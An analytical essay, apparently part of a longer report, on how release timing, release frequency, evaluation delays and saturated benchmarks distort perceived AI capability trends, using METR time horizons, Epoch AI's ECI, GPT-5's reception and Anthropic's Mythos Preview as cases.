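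More frequent releases lower the average age of the newest public model, even if the delay between finishing and releasing each model stays the same. If releases go from every six months to every two, the newest public model is two months younger on average. Someone who tracks the best public model day by day sees two months of extra progress during the change, although companies are building models no faster. Each step is also smaller, which affects how people perceive progress.

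### How the charts date their models

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's time horizon against its release date, and METR still does. Epoch AI does the same with the ECI. Release dates are public and exact, unlike most dates of first internal use. Because both charts use release dates, the formulas for L apply to both.

METR's chart covers mainly public models, except for the early version of Mythos Preview, and it leaves out some public models. METR warns that its results are not "a complete record of the most capable models". It chooses which models to test partly by whether companies or others use the results to assess the risks of autonomous AI, and sometimes tests a model just out of curiosity. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon.

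Scores can also arrive long after a model's release. METR's update log and Epoch AI's release dates show evaluation delays of 39 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 55 days for GPT-5.2 and 77 days for Gemini 3 Pro. The delay for DeepSeek-V3 was six months. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model at the time on ECI, the other main index, so METR's chart lacked the top ECI model for 11 weeks.

An evaluation delay does less lasting damage than a release delay. METR plots a late score at the model's release date, not the test date, so the gap in the chart disappears once the score is in. Until then, the newest part of the chart is too low. At a 131-day doubling time, adding a one-month evaluation delay to a 2.5-month release delay raises the hidden factor from 1.5 to about 1.8 for someone who reads off the latest point. A model that METR never tests distorts the trend only if it would have set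 a record.

The lag is much longer in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of papers that evaluate AI models, found that the median paper was about 10 ECI points behind the frontier of its time. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so 10 points is almost ten months of progress. The gap also widened by about 4 points a year, so a reader who judged progress by the models in these papers would have seen the frontier rise by about 8.4 points a year, a third more slowly than it did. This is a real example of the effect of a rising L. Slow publication may not be the only cause, since researchers can also choose an older model because it is cheaper or easier to get.

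Epoch AI dates the earliest models in its chart by a different rule. Three of the 17 record-setting models in its trend analysis are Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG, from December 2021 and January 2022. The accompanying table lists all three as unreleased, so their dates must be those of announcements, not releases. The chart therefore follows the documented frontier at first and the public one later. This switch adds a delay partway through the early period, which makes early growth look a little slower than it was. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

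Nobody has published a comparable chart that plots models by date of first internal use. Only the companies have all the dates, and outsiders with inside access cannot always share what they learn. METR had a high degree of access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and could share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

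### The dispute over o3

In the spring of 2025, participants in an online forum argued about how release dates affect METR's trend. The argument was prompted by o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released on April 16, 2025. The model scored about an hour and a half on METR's measure, above the trend line METR had published a month earlier.

One critic asked what the chart would have shown if OpenAI had let METR test o3 in December. By the critic's dates, OpenAI announced o1 on September 12 and o3 on December 19, 98 days later. The time horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 90 between the two, a factor of 2.25. At that pace it would grow by a factor of 5.7 every seven months, whereas METR's trend had it doubling. The best public model should then have had a time horizon of about 4.6 hours by early May. None did, so people would have thought that AI was far behind schedule.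 With the same models but a later test of o3, people actually thought that it was ahead.

An error in the example helps show how fragile such estimates are. The 40-minute score belongs to the full version of o1, which OpenAI released on December 17, according to Epoch AI's table. The September 12 model was o1-preview, which scored 22 minutes. With the right date for o1, the critic's method would compare two models two days apart and give a doubling time of less than two days.

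One of the people behind METR's analysis replied that a trend should never rest on two models. Any one model's score can easily be off by a factor of two, or its date by a couple of months. A company may change its release schedule, or the testers may get less out of one model than another. A company that is barely at the frontier may also release a slightly better model just before the leader releases a much better one. Over many models, these errors average out. The same person pointed out that METR uses public release dates, which are less arbitrary than announcement or testing dates.

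Another participant agreed that the time to release varies but thought it varies too little to matter much, and did not expect the trend to predict anything to within six months. Someone else noted that the o3 of December seemed to be a completely different model from the o3 that METR tested in April. If so, dating April's score to December would credit OpenAI with an ability it may not yet have had. The critic later withdrew part of the argument after finding that o3 was close to the trend if the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, were left out.

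The replies are right about random variation, since delays that typically stray 2 months from their average flatten the slope of a six-year series by only about 1 percent. But if all companies shorten or lengthen their delays together, adding more models doesn't reduce the error. A long series still limits it somewhat. If delays fall by five months over six years of development, growth looks only about 7 percent faster.

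Recent estimates often use much shorter periods. *AGI Progress Journal* gives a doubling time of 45.5 days for the preceding six months alone. If the delay fell by two months during a six-month window, eight months of progress would appear in six, and growth would look a third faster. The critic's complaint is strong against estimates like this and much weaker against METR's original trend.

### Did shorter delays produce the acceleration since 2024?

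By several measures, AI progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI studied 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept those that set a new record on the ECI. It fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, and the fit was best when the lines met at April 8, 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, an acceleration of 85 percent, which Epoch AI rounds to 90. The same method showed a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

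The acceleration is fairly well established, but its size is not. Epoch AI randomly resampled its data 2,000 times, and two lines scored better than one in about 90 percent of the resamples on one statistical criterion and about 80 percent on another. Both criteria penalize extra parameters. The 90 percent interval for the ratio of the two slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with smooth exponential growth.

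Shorter delays alone probably don't explain the whole acceleration. Gemini 3 Pro set the last record in the data on November 18, 2025, just over 19 months after the breakpoint. At 15.5 points a year, the index gained about 25 points in that time, which would have taken almost 36 months of development at the old rate. If the true rate never changed, the companies must have cut the delay by more than 16 months, so the models of April 2024 must have been at least 16 months old when they came out. Even GPT-4, counted from the end of pretraining, was only about 7 months old at release.

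A fall in the delay from 7 to 2 months is closer to what the known dates allow. Over the same window, it puts 24 months of development into 19 months of releases, which makes growth look 26 percent faster. After correcting for this, the ECI would still have risen by about 12.2 points a year, 47 percent faster than before the breakpoint. Shorter delays could account for nearly all of the measured speedup only if growth after the breakpoint were 1.3 times the earlier rate, the very bottom of Epoch AI's interval, and the delay had fallen by just under 6 months.

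For the time horizon, the case is less clear. For shorter delays to produce the whole 40 percent acceleration, the delay would have to fall by more than five months between October 2024 and late November 2025. If shorter delays produced an apparent gain of 26 percent, the true acceleration would be only 11 percent. But no known dates show such a fall in that period. The best candidate is o1, but its ten-month delay is counted from the underlying research. Delays for later models would have to be counted the same way, and nobody outside the companies knows when the research behind those models began.

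Changes in release delay most distort trends measured within a single year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), published in August 2025, put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year so far, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Going from 185 to 135 days makes growth 37 percent faster. Over less than eight months of releases, a fall of about three months in the delay could produce that entire increase.

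Release timing also can't explain why some measures sped up more than others. A change in the delay shifts a model's date but not its scores, so it should speed up every trend by the same percentage, as long as the trends use the same models over the same period. The ECI and the time horizon sped up by quite different amounts, although part of the difference may come from their different breakpoints and selections of models.

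Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives a better test, using four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built. One index combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the other uses the WeirdML V2 benchmark, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data, from a single straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity, and checked how well each predicted the following six months.

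Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, the data were best described by two lines, one for reasoning models such as o1 and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the rest. Other accelerating curves also fit individual measures well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

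WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. If shorter delays had caused the acceleration elsewhere, WeirdML scores should have accelerated too. This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models and might have missed a change in slope. Epoch AI suggests another possible reason for the steady trend, which is that WeirdML tightly limits attempts and tools, unlike the conditions that companies have recently trained for.

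Epoch AI also guarded against one effect of release timing. In a plain list of record-setting models, a period with many releases contributes many points, so frequent releases can look like fast progress. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis with a value for every day, drawing a straight line from each record to the next, and its main conclusions held. This method accounts for the release interval but not the release delay. If every model had come out three months earlier, the daily values would just have shifted three months earlier too.

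A one-time cut in the delay also produces a jump in the measured trend. At the ECI's old rate of 8.3 points a year, releasing models three months sooner would add about 2 points. The jump when reasoning models first appeared is therefore weaker evidence of a real change than the steeper slope that followed, because delays could explain that slope only if they kept falling.

The easy range that Fithian found in METR's tasks can't explain why the time horizon grew faster after October 2024, where Epoch AI found the break in METR's trend. The time horizon should grow fast within that range, between roughly 2 and 30 minutes, but the best models were leaving it by then. On METR's scores, the time horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 30 minutes with the revised Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, so the easy range could make 2024 look fast compared with earlier years.

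Changes in training are a more direct explanation. Epoch AI notes that around the time of the acceleration, companies began training models with much more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and letting them use more computation on each question. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward the model automatically. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

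The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* also links the fast pace to reinforcement learning. It compares tenfold growth a year, or a doubling about every 110 days, with the 3.3-fold yearly growth of METR's original trend. The post predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

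Growth in the ECI had not slowed by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This was five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra, and above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is a single data point.

Release timing could account for part of that five-point step. Astra came out in early September, a little over two months before Fable 5.2, and at 15.5 points a year the index should have gained about 3 points in that time. The other 2 points equal about seven weeks of progress at that rate. OpenAI had held Astra back by some weeks for safety work. If Astra waited seven weeks longer than Fable 5.2 did between first internal use and release, the two models would lie on the same steady trend. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the dates needed to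 check this.

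## Frequent small releases and the belief that progress has stalled

When companies release models more often, each new model improves less on the one before it, even if progress is as fast as ever. The average improvement per release is the rate of progress multiplied by the time between releases. Epoch AI estimates that the best public reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024. At that rate, models released two years apart would differ by 28 points on average, and models released three months apart by 3.5.

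A step of 3.5 points is close to the index's margin of error. The 90 percent interval is 3.2 points wide for o3's score and 5.9 for that of GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released in April 2026. Someone who compares each new model only with the one from three months earlier may find no clear gain four times in a row, even though the index rises by 14 points over the year.

Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, a newsletter post written when GPT-5 came out, argues that progress on tests had felt slower for a while because releases were so frequent and each step was smaller, although the overall trend was still strong.

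### Release intervals since 2020

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months later. It made two releases in between, according to *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, came out in January 2022, and ChatGPT followed late that year. The gaps between releases were therefore about 20, 10 and 4 months.

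Epoch AI's release dates and scores allow a more careful count for later years. The table includes only releases that raised the company's best ECI score, which leaves out small, cheap models and minor updates.

| Company | Period | Releases that raised its best score | Average interval | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to December 2024 | 5 | 129 days | 3.3 points |
| OpenAI | December 2024 to April 2026 | 8 | 62 days | 2.4 points |
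| Anthropic | July 2023 to October 2024 | 4 | 117 days | 3.7 points |
| Anthropic | October 2024 to June 2026 | 9 | 66 days | 3.1 points |
| Google | May 2023 to December 2024 | 4 | 144 days | 5.1 points |
| Google | December 2024 to August 2026 | 6 | 102 days | 3.7 points |

The interval between releases roughly halved at OpenAI and Anthropic and fell by almost a third at Google. The improvement from one release to the next shrank less than the interval because the models were also improving faster. The data leave out some early models, such as the first Claude, so the early intervals may be slightly overestimated.

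The steps were smaller still for the industry as a whole. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, eleven models set a new overall record, one every 49 days on average. The average gain was 1.8 points, and the largest was 3.2. By contrast, the record GPT-4 set in March 2023 lasted almost a year.

The intervals grew again in the second half of 2026. OpenAI took more than four months to beat GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 7 points higher. Anthropic took five months to beat Fable 5 with Fable 5.2, which scored more than 11 points higher. Both gains were larger than the 5 or 6 points expected over those intervals at a rate of 14 points a year.

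### What people expected of GPT-5, and what they concluded

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, in the middle of the period of small releases. The name alone made disappointment likely, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been so important. Many people had also expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

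OpenAI raised expectations further. Before the GPT-5 launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted an image from a Star Wars film. At the launch, he compared GPT-4o to a college student and GPT-5 to a "PhD level expert in anything". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models".

Much of the press concluded that progress was slowing. *New Scientist* wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown, and the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall". Reports about unreleased models had already raised that question in late 2024. Cal Newport, in the *New Yorker* article *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, found GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others.

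Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, at first saw "good progress on many fronts" but no giant leap in *GPT-5 hot take*. Two days later, in *GPT-5*, he called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He argued that people had widely seen GPT-4 as a radical advance over GPT-3, whereas GPT-5 was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier.

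The comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3 spans 34 months, while the comparison of GPT-5 with Grok 4 spans 29 days. Obsolete makes the same complaint about the press coverage, which judged GPT-4 against much older technology and GPT-5 against many recent rivals.

David Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, drew a different conclusion. In an August 9 post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" in predicting that one leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specializing. But he also saw "strong improvement", so he was not claiming that progress had stopped. He also allowed that the situation could change, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*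 (2025).

Sacks was right that no company had a commanding lead in public models, but close scores do not show how fast the whole group is improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another on the index's original scale. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the ten were about four months of progress apart. When rivals are that close and release at different times, the newest model is often the best, and companies keep overtaking one another whether progress is fast or slow. Sacks's evidence also came only from public models, so it would have missed a company pulling ahead with an unreleased model.

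People could easily mistake the lack of a runaway leader for a lack of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would pick up the idea that progress was slowing and see less urgency in preparing for much more powerful AI. An AI safety advocate quoted by Obsolete said people in Washington were already discussing the implications of GPT-5's "failure".

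### What the tests measured

GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, and the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to record-setting reasoning models gives 150.07 for its release date. The two numbers match partly because GPT-5 is one of the 13 models used to fit the line. A forecast made in advance is a fairer test. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford predicted that METR would measure a time horizon of 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90 percent range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours and 17 minutes.

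GPT-5's gain looks large or small depending on the model used for comparison:

| Earlier model | Release | ECI score | Time before GPT-5 | GPT-5's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 29 months | 23.8 points |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 15 months | 21.2 points |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 8 months | 7.3 points |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4 months | 2.9 points |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 2 months | 2.5 points |
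| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 1 month | 3.1 points |

GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 is 24 points, eight times its gain over o3. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the public would have seen the whole gain at once.

GPT-5's gain over o3 was a little small even for the 113 days between their releases. At 14 points a year, it should have been about 4.3 points, but it was 2.9. It fell short because o3 had been 1.4 points above the trend line, while GPT-5 was almost exactly on it.

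GPT-5 also improved on o3 in ways that an index of test scores mostly doesn't measure. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5's answers with reasoning were about 80 percent less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. GPT-5 reached better results with 50 to 80 percent less output. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.

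Small steps could mislead careful observers too. Understanding AI judged GPT-5 a solid model but saw no big jump in the previous six months, and took this as a possible sign that reasoning models were reaching diminishing returns. There had been no big jump, but the record had risen four times in that period, by 2.0, 2.4, 0.5 and 2.5 points. The total of 7.3 points is slightly more than six months of progress at the long-run rate.

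### GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 compared

The press often claimed that GPT-5 was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Epoch AI checked this by comparing each model with the previous full generation. The time horizon measured by METR rose from 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4, a 36-fold increase, and then to more than 2 hours for GPT-5, a 25-fold increase.

The second gain was smaller, but it took less time. A 36-fold gain over 34 months means doubling about every 6.6 months, and a 25-fold gain over 29 months means doubling about every 6.2 months. By this measure, progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was as fast as before, or slightly faster.

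Epoch AI also compared scores on widely cited benchmarks from each period and found large gains for both generations. This part of the comparison is weaker because the benchmarks were mainly ones on which the earlier model struggled, which left plenty of room to improve each time. It also measured gains in raw percentage points, although going from 90 to 95 percent may be harder than going from 50 to 55.

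Epoch AI also found no results for the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or on two mathematics benchmarks. It instead used a version from June 2023 for GPQA Diamond and one of the mathematics benchmarks, and a version from April 2024 for the other. It therefore calls the measured gains a loose lower bound, which assumes that the later versions were at least as good as the original. That may not hold for the June version, which scores 121.9 on the ECI against 126.2 for the March version, though the error ranges overlap.

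The framework of Ho and colleagues gives an even more favorable result, with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many people felt the reverse was true. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had already seen most of the improvement because there was a much larger number of notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or that the scores for the older models may be unreliable because few test results exist for them.

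### Saturated tests hide gains

Old benchmarks also made GPT-5 look like a minor advance. Obsolete asked the *New Scientist* writer which benchmarks showed a slowdown, and the answer was MMLU and HumanEval. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 percent, GPT-4 scored 86 percent, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, GPT-4 solved 67 percent, and GPT-5 solved 93.4 percent.

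GPT-5 couldn't have repeated GPT-4's 67-point gain on HumanEval, because only 33 points were left. But it cut the failure rate by four-fifths, from 33 percent to 6.6 percent. The gain is clear even in raw points on SWE-bench Verified, a harder programming test in which models try to fix real problems in existing software. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8 percent of the problems, and GPT-5 solved 65 percent.

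The way a test is marked can also make progress seem to stall. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested four OpenAI models on the same 615 questions about business cases. With partial credit, GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.9 percent, GPT-4.1 scored 80.7, GPT-5 scored 84.9 and GPT-5.4 scored 87.2. The gains shrink from 16.8 points to 4.2 and then to 2.3, so progress seems to be slowing. But when only complete answers counted, the score rose from 13.2 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to 47.6 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 still failed to answer more than half the questions completely, so the test had plenty of room to show further gains.

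Harder tests can overstate progress because they favor the easily checked tasks that reinforcement learning improves most, as Wildeford points out. The jump on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weaker evidence of progress in areas such as writing or research than in coding.

### Most users had not tried the better models

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select it from a menu. On a given day, fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan used one, according to figures from Altman that Willison (2025) quotes. After GPT-5 launched, these shares rose to 7 and 24 percent.

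Wildeford estimated that about 98 percent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users paid nothing. Most of them therefore knew AI mainly through GPT-4o and other models that answered without extended reasoning. GPT-4o's ECI score rose only from 128.8 in May 2024 to 129.4 in November, while the highest score among public models rose to 142.7 by December, with o1. The better models were public, but these users saw little sign of the progress in their own use.

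Altman's figures are daily shares, so the share of people who had ever tried a reasoning model must have been higher. The figures also don't show what users believed about AI progress. Still, they help explain why GPT-5 did not impress more people. Experts had already used o3, so the new model was a small improvement for them. Free users could have seen an improvement of about 20 points, but only when ChatGPT gave them the reasoning version, and more than nine in ten still did not use reasoning on a typical day.

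GPT-5 in ChatGPT relied on an automatic switch that sent simple questions to a fast model and hard ones to a reasoning model. In a post reported by 9to5Mac (2025), Altman acknowledged that the switch was down for much of launch day, which may have made GPT-5 seem less capable.

Later models show a similar trade-off between speed and ability. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model from May 2026, scored 143.6 on the ECI, about the same as o1, which was released seventeen months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro, from the same generation, scored 161.7. Two people who both said they used GPT-5.5 could therefore have formed very different ideas of what AI could do.

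### Where the skeptics had a point

Release timing only partly explains GPT-5's reception. OpenAI had previously increased training computation about a hundredfold with each full generation, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February 2025. Epoch AI attributes this to new post-training methods that teach models to reason. In its rough illustration, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pretraining could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain. OpenAI probably lacked the time and data to apply these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and it was under competitive pressure to release something.

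Some people expected GPT-5 to show what a much larger training run could do, and they were right that it didn't. GPT-4.5 was the closest thing to such a test. It disappointed many people and scored 5 points below o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier. But it was the best model without reasoning up to that point, about 2 points above the trend. Larger training runs still helped, but the new methods helped much more, so GPT-5's modest improvement over o3 was weak evidence for or against the value of scale.

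GPT-5 also had real flaws. Within hours of the launch, users were posting examples of its basic errors and criticizing a faulty physics demonstration from the launch event. At least two of OpenAI's charts had bars that did not match their numbers. Marcus reported that GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and failed at tasks involving vision, as its predecessors had. These failures are compatible with steady progress on the ECI, because average scores can rise a great deal while a particular weakness persists, but they do undercut the promise of an expert in any subject.

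GPT-5 was also evidence against the most dramatic forecasts. After OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, some people thought that reasoning models might improve extremely fast during 2025. Wildeford argues that if they had been right, GPT-5 would have been a leap, and it wasn't. The existing trend supports the skeptics on this point, but a model that falls on that trend is evidence of neither explosive growth nor stagnation.

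### Can any scale show the size of a step?

A more basic objection applies to both sides. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale on which one unit always represents the same amount of AI capability. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, since a rise from 1 to 2 degrees is as large as one from 2 to 3. With exam marks, by contrast, a student who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but it makes no sense to call the first student 50 percent better.

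Epoch AI intends equal gains on the ECI to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in Epoch AI's formula. Other curves fit the data about as well and would space the models somewhat differently. Lewis grants that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. The bigger difficulty is that even a perfect measure of the ability to answer benchmark questions might not measure capability in general.

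The relative size of the steps between GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on the scale used. In minutes of time horizon, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Lewis. In doublings of the time horizon, it was about 10 percent smaller than the earlier step. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, it was possibly twice as large. All three scales rank the models in the same order, and choosing among them is a matter of judgment.

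Lewis's argument weakens the claim that GPT-5 was exactly on trend as much as the claim that it showed a slowdown, since both assume that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. It affects the point about small releases less, because any scale that ranks o3 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 must show a larger step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from o3 to GPT-5. Splitting an advance into several releases makes each step smaller than the whole, even though the number of points in each step may be arbitrary.

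Ranking models or counting records would not solve the problem. Lewis imagines a company with a far stronger unreleased model. If the company releases it all at once, the count of record-setting models rises by only one, and progress seems slow. If the company releases a hundred intermediate versions first, the count shows an unprecedented burst. Frequent releases can therefore make progress look fast to someone who counts them, even though they can also make it look slow to someone who judges each one separately.

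The objection also bears on the acceleration of 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizon. Lewis suggests that the two measures may share a flaw. Many new benchmarks from 2024 onward tested reasoning, and they separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks have a similar break between a set of very short tasks and the longer ones. In both cases, steady improvement could look faster once models reach the newer or harder tests. Lewis acknowledges that a real acceleration would fit the same data and that the argument is "far from conclusive". Still, the possible flaw makes the agreement between the two measures weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems.

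### The record after GPT-5

For three months, new releases seemed to support the August 2025 verdict that progress had stalled. GPT-5 Pro raised the record by 0.3 points in October, and no other model beat that score until mid-November, when the public frontier was almost 4 points below the trend. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's next coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and called the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

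The record then returned to the trend line within weeks, as Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 on November 18 and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 on December 11. An observer who measured progress from August to early November would have found almost none, but extending the period to December would have shown the usual amount.

Time horizons also grew quickly. On METR's enlarged task set, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours and 23 minutes, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*. Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly 5 hours in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026, so the longest horizon more than tripled in six months.

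By June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, the ECI record was 12.5 points above GPT-5's score. Seven releases contributed to that gain, and none added more than 3.2 points. GPT-5 ranked first of 136 models when it was released, and Epoch AI now ranks it 71st of 242. By this measure, the prediction that AI would not get much better was wrong, though no single release clearly refuted it.

The public frontier stalled again that summer, with no new public model beating Fable 5 from June 9 until early September. In July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, but each scored slightly below its maker's existing best. Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were using Model 2, and by August 7 OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra, which would beat Fable 5 by more than 6 points.

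## Late and restricted releases and the impression of a sudden leap

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat the ECI record by about 6.5 points after nearly three months without a new record. At 14 points a year, the best models would have gained a little over 3 points in that time. About half of the increase was therefore ordinary progress that had built up while the public record did not change, and only the rest could be a real leap.

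### A long wait, a one-time gain and a faster pace

Suppose a company's models improve by 12 points a year on a benchmark, and the company releases nothing for eight months. Its next model will score 8 points higher than the last even if progress has not sped up. Customers will see a leap, but the new score will fall on the old trend line when plotted by release date.

A company can also make a one-time gain, for example by learning to train a much larger model, and then keep improving at the old rate from a higher level. Or it can start improving faster, so that each new model lies further above the old trend line than the last. This table shows how far above that line the company's best model would be in each case.

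| What happened | On release day | 3 months later | 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a long wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A one-time gain of 5 points | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The pace doubled 3 months before the release | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A single release can't separate a one-time gain from a faster pace. That takes later models.

A long delay can't put a model above the trend line either. Most charts date models by release, so holding a model back gives it a later date but the same score, which puts it below the trend line for models released promptly.

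### Mythos Preview against Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight of its record-setting models on its own version of the ECI, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line when Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released to the public nine days later, was about 1.0 point above it, within the usual error.

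At 13.6 points a year, 5.8 points are worth 5.1 months of progress, and 1.0 point is worth less than one month.

The five-month estimate is uncertain. When Anthropic recalculated the index in June, the best version of Mythos Preview scored 158.9, with a 95 percent interval from 156.2 to 162.8. If the April score was about as uncertain, the model was between 3 and 10 points above the line, or roughly 3 to 9 months ahead. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could raise or lower the model's score.

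The result also depends on the date assigned to Mythos Preview. The next table shows the result for three dates, with the older models kept at their release dates.

| Date used for Mythos Preview | Points above the line | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| February 24, first wide internal use | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| April 7, announcement and restricted release | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| June 9, general release of a model of the same class | 3.5 | 3.0 |

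A later announcement date makes a model's leap above the trend smaller. Mythos Preview would have been above the trend even if Anthropic had not announced it until June, so the wait did not cause the leap.

The February figure is not a fair comparison, however, because it dates one model by internal use and the others by release. Anthropic's staff must have used the earlier models before release too. If they did so for L days on average, dating every model by first internal use puts Mythos Preview

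5.8 + 13.6 × (42 − L) / 365

points above the line. The 42 is the number of days between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. With L at 12 days, the time between outside testers' first access to Opus 4.6 and its launch, the excess is 6.9 points. With L at 42 days it is 5.8 again, and with L at 76 days, or 2.5 months, it is 4.5.

The excess would vanish only if Anthropic's staff had used the earlier models for an average of about six and a half months before release, and no known date suggests they did. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi thinks that Anthropic probably evaluated Mythos Preview after a longer delay than other models. If so, L is below 42 and the real leap was somewhat larger than 5.8 points.

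Any figure based on February 24 is questionable because the score is for the finished April version, and Anthropic's staff may have had a weaker model in February.

### "Eight months of progress in two"

Anthropic also checked whether the pace of progress had changed. It fitted two connected lines to its record-setting models, placing the join at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the lines joined.

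An analysis posted online that spring used the top of this range. With the join at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, 4.3 times as fast. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview was announced, so the analysis concluded that Anthropic had made more than eight months of progress in two. Reading the scores off Anthropic's chart gave a smaller jump of about 8 points, or six months of progress. The analysis calculated that if the faster pace continued, time horizons might double every month, and by the end of 2026 models could do tasks that take people several years. But its author thought Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

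The steepest slope rests almost entirely on one new model, so it depends heavily on dates. Take the 8 points read off the chart:

| How the two models are dated | Days between them | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 by release, Mythos Preview by announcement | 61 | 48 |
| Opus 4.6 by outside testers' first access, Mythos Preview by internal use | 31 | 94 |
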